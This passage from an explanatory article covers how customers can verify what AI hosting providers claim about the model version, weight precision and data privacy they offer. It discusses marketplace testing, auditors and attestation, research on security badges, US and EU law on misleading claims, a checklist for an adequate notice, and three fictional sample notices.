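A marketplace can run far more tests than one customer can, and it can remove a dishonest provider for all its customers at once. OpenRouter plans to run regular baited-prompt tests and keeps a public list of providers' security announcements. At launch, the list included statements from Novita, Phala and Together.

A marketplace can also fine sellers. *Trust, but verify* (2025) describes a decentralised network that checks for computers whose answers differ statistically from the rest and combines this with financial rewards and penalties. This works only if most of the network's members are honest. If most switched to the same cheap model, the honest members would look like outliers and lose money.

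A marketplace has mixed incentives because it needs customers' trust but also earns money from providers' sales. Its actions can also be hard to follow from outside. OpenRouter says some affected providers have published nothing. Someone who bought directly from one of them wouldn't have received the notice OpenRouter sent its own customers.

| Approach | Who pays | Who can verify | What a non-expert sees after a failure |
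|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | The provider, very little | Nobody outside, until a leak or an investigation | Nothing |
| User's software refuses | Developers, and users who lose features | Anyone who runs the software | A request that doesn't go through, often with a vague error |
| Independent auditor | Usually the provider, otherwise volunteers | The auditor, and experts who can repeat the work | A withdrawn certificate, if the app displays it |
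| Marketplace tests and delists | The marketplace, and indirectly its customers | The marketplace | A missing provider, and perhaps an email |

These approaches are more useful together than separately. Software should verify signatures and refuse to send the prompt if they fail, because it can do both in seconds before every session. An auditor should judge what the measured code does, and a marketplace should repeat the statistical tests. The label should then include their findings and name the auditor and marketplace. If there are no such findings, the label should include a statement that nobody outside the company has checked.

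### What people understand from a badge

Research on web browsers suggests that many people won't notice when a badge disappears. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary tasks on a banking website and gradually removed the signs of a secure connection. Nobody withheld a password when the browser's security indicators disappeared. The site normally showed each customer a personal picture as a sign that it was genuine. When the researchers removed the picture, 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

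People may also read too much into a badge they do notice. In 2023 Google announced that its Chrome browser would drop the lock icon, which showed that a connection was encrypted. In the company's 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the lock meant. Google wanted to stop people from taking the lock as a sign that a website was trustworthy, since phishing sites use encrypted connections too.

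Both findings come from websites, so the percentages may not carry over to AI services. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students about trust in language models, but didn't test labels. Students who were unsure how the models work trusted ChatGPT more than those who felt they understood them. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the students rated their own understanding. If the pattern holds more widely, users who are unsure how the models work are the least likely to look for a warning, even though they need it most.

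The browser research suggests that software should stop a risky request rather than rely on a badge that changes colour. It also suggests that labels should name the specific guarantee, because people who see only "encrypted" or "verified" may assume guarantees that don't apply.

### The law on misleading claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

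The FTC has applied these rules to encryption. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 while keeping keys that could have let Zoom access customers' meetings. The settlement imposed no fine but required a security programme and barred Zoom from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. An AI company that advertises end-to-end encryption should therefore be able to say where each end is and who holds the keys.

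The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers false statements, omissions, and true statements presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer about a product's main characteristics. It also bans companies from displaying a trust mark without authorisation. Courts can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. The directive protects only consumers, so the law firm would have to rely on its contract and on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

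Newer AI laws require little disclosure about which model answers a request. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, and requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Neither law specifically requires a company that hosts someone else's model to tell customers that it has switched from 16-bit to 4-bit weights. If the company still advertises 16-bit weights, the older rules on deception apply. If it lists only a model name, a customer would have to argue that leaving out the precision was misleading.

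### What a notice should contain

An adequate notice has to answer the questions on which current labels go wrong. It should state:

1. Which of the four guarantees the service claims, and which it doesn't. "Unknown" needs to be a separate answer from "no". OpenRouter already makes this distinction for customers' private endpoints, where "Declared non-ZDR" means that the customer says data is kept and "Not declared" means that nobody has said.
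2. Which model and settings the claim covers. Microsoft's Azure offers a precedent. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its confidential inference service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.
3. What the evidence is, and whether it applies to this answer, to a sample of answers or only to the company's policy.
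4. Who did the checking, who paid and when. Dates matter because protections change under the same name. When Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said that the complete set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.
5. Which companies can read the text on the way, including gateways and any outside tools.
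6. How the check can be wrong. For a statistical test, this means the false-alarm rate and the size of substitution it would probably miss. For attestation, it means whom the user still has to trust.
7. What happens after a failure. Bednar found that a gateway recorded failed checks on Venice's route but sent the requests anyway, so "we check every server" would have been true and still misleading.

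Most people won't read seven items before asking a question. The app can show the first and last items in a sentence or two and put the rest behind a link. The service should also publish the notice in machine-readable form, so a program can reject a service that lacks a guarantee its user needs. Venice does part of this by listing each model's privacy mode and TEE support in its API.

### Three sample notices

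The following notices are illustrations for three fictional services. The first service uses attestation:

> Northgate runs Llama 3.3 70B with Meta's published 16-bit weights. At 14:02 today, before sending your message, this app checked signed reports from the Intel and NVIDIA chips in our server. The reports cover the model, its settings and the software that reads your text. That software keeps no copy of your message, and no gateway can read it. We paid Larkfield Security to review the software, which it did on 3 November 2026, but it could have missed a flaw. You are also trusting Intel, NVIDIA and our data centre, Hollis Hosting, because someone with physical access to the server could defeat these protections. If a check fails, the app will not send your message and will tell you which one failed.

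The second has passed a statistical test:

> Brightwater offers Llama 3.3 70B with 8-bit weights. On 1 December 2026 Penrose Testing, which we pay, sent us 400 requests and compared our answers with those from its own copy of the model. It found no significant difference. This test wrongly fails about 1 honest service in 100. It misses about 1 in 5 services that use another model for a tenth of their answers, and it cannot confirm any single answer. It does not test privacy. We can read your messages, and so can any gateway you use. We promise to delete them after answering, but nobody has checked that we do. Penrose repeats the test monthly. If we fail, we will email all customers within a day.

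The third relies on the provider's word:

> Harbour says it runs Llama 3.3 70B with 16-bit weights and deletes your messages after answering. Nobody outside Harbour has checked either statement. Our staff, our hosting company and any gateway you use may be able to read your messages. Our contract with you includes both promises. If we find that we have broken one, we will tell you within three days, but we might not find out.

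### Why one badge would mislead

Suppose a marketplace gave both Northgate and Brightwater a green "Verified" badge. Each would have passed a real check, but a law firm choosing the cheaper one might send its contract to Brightwater, whose staff can read it.

The badge would also hide how much each check covers. Northgate's app verifies the server before the firm sends anything, and the result applies to the answers in that session. Brightwater's test covers 400 requests a month. If the company serves a million requests a day, the test covers one in 75,000, and the company could switch models the day after it. The firm would learn of a failure at Northgate before sending its contract, but might not learn of one at Brightwater until a month later, after the company had sent out some 30 million answers.

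Brightwater could still suit someone who wants to summarise public web pages at a low price. A researcher who needs 1,000 answers for a benchmark should be more careful, because a service that substitutes another model on a tenth of its requests would spoil about 100 of them. Such a service has a one in five chance of passing the test. All three customers could choose sensibly if the badges read "Model and privacy checked before sending" for Northgate and "Model tested monthly, privacy not checked" for Brightwater.
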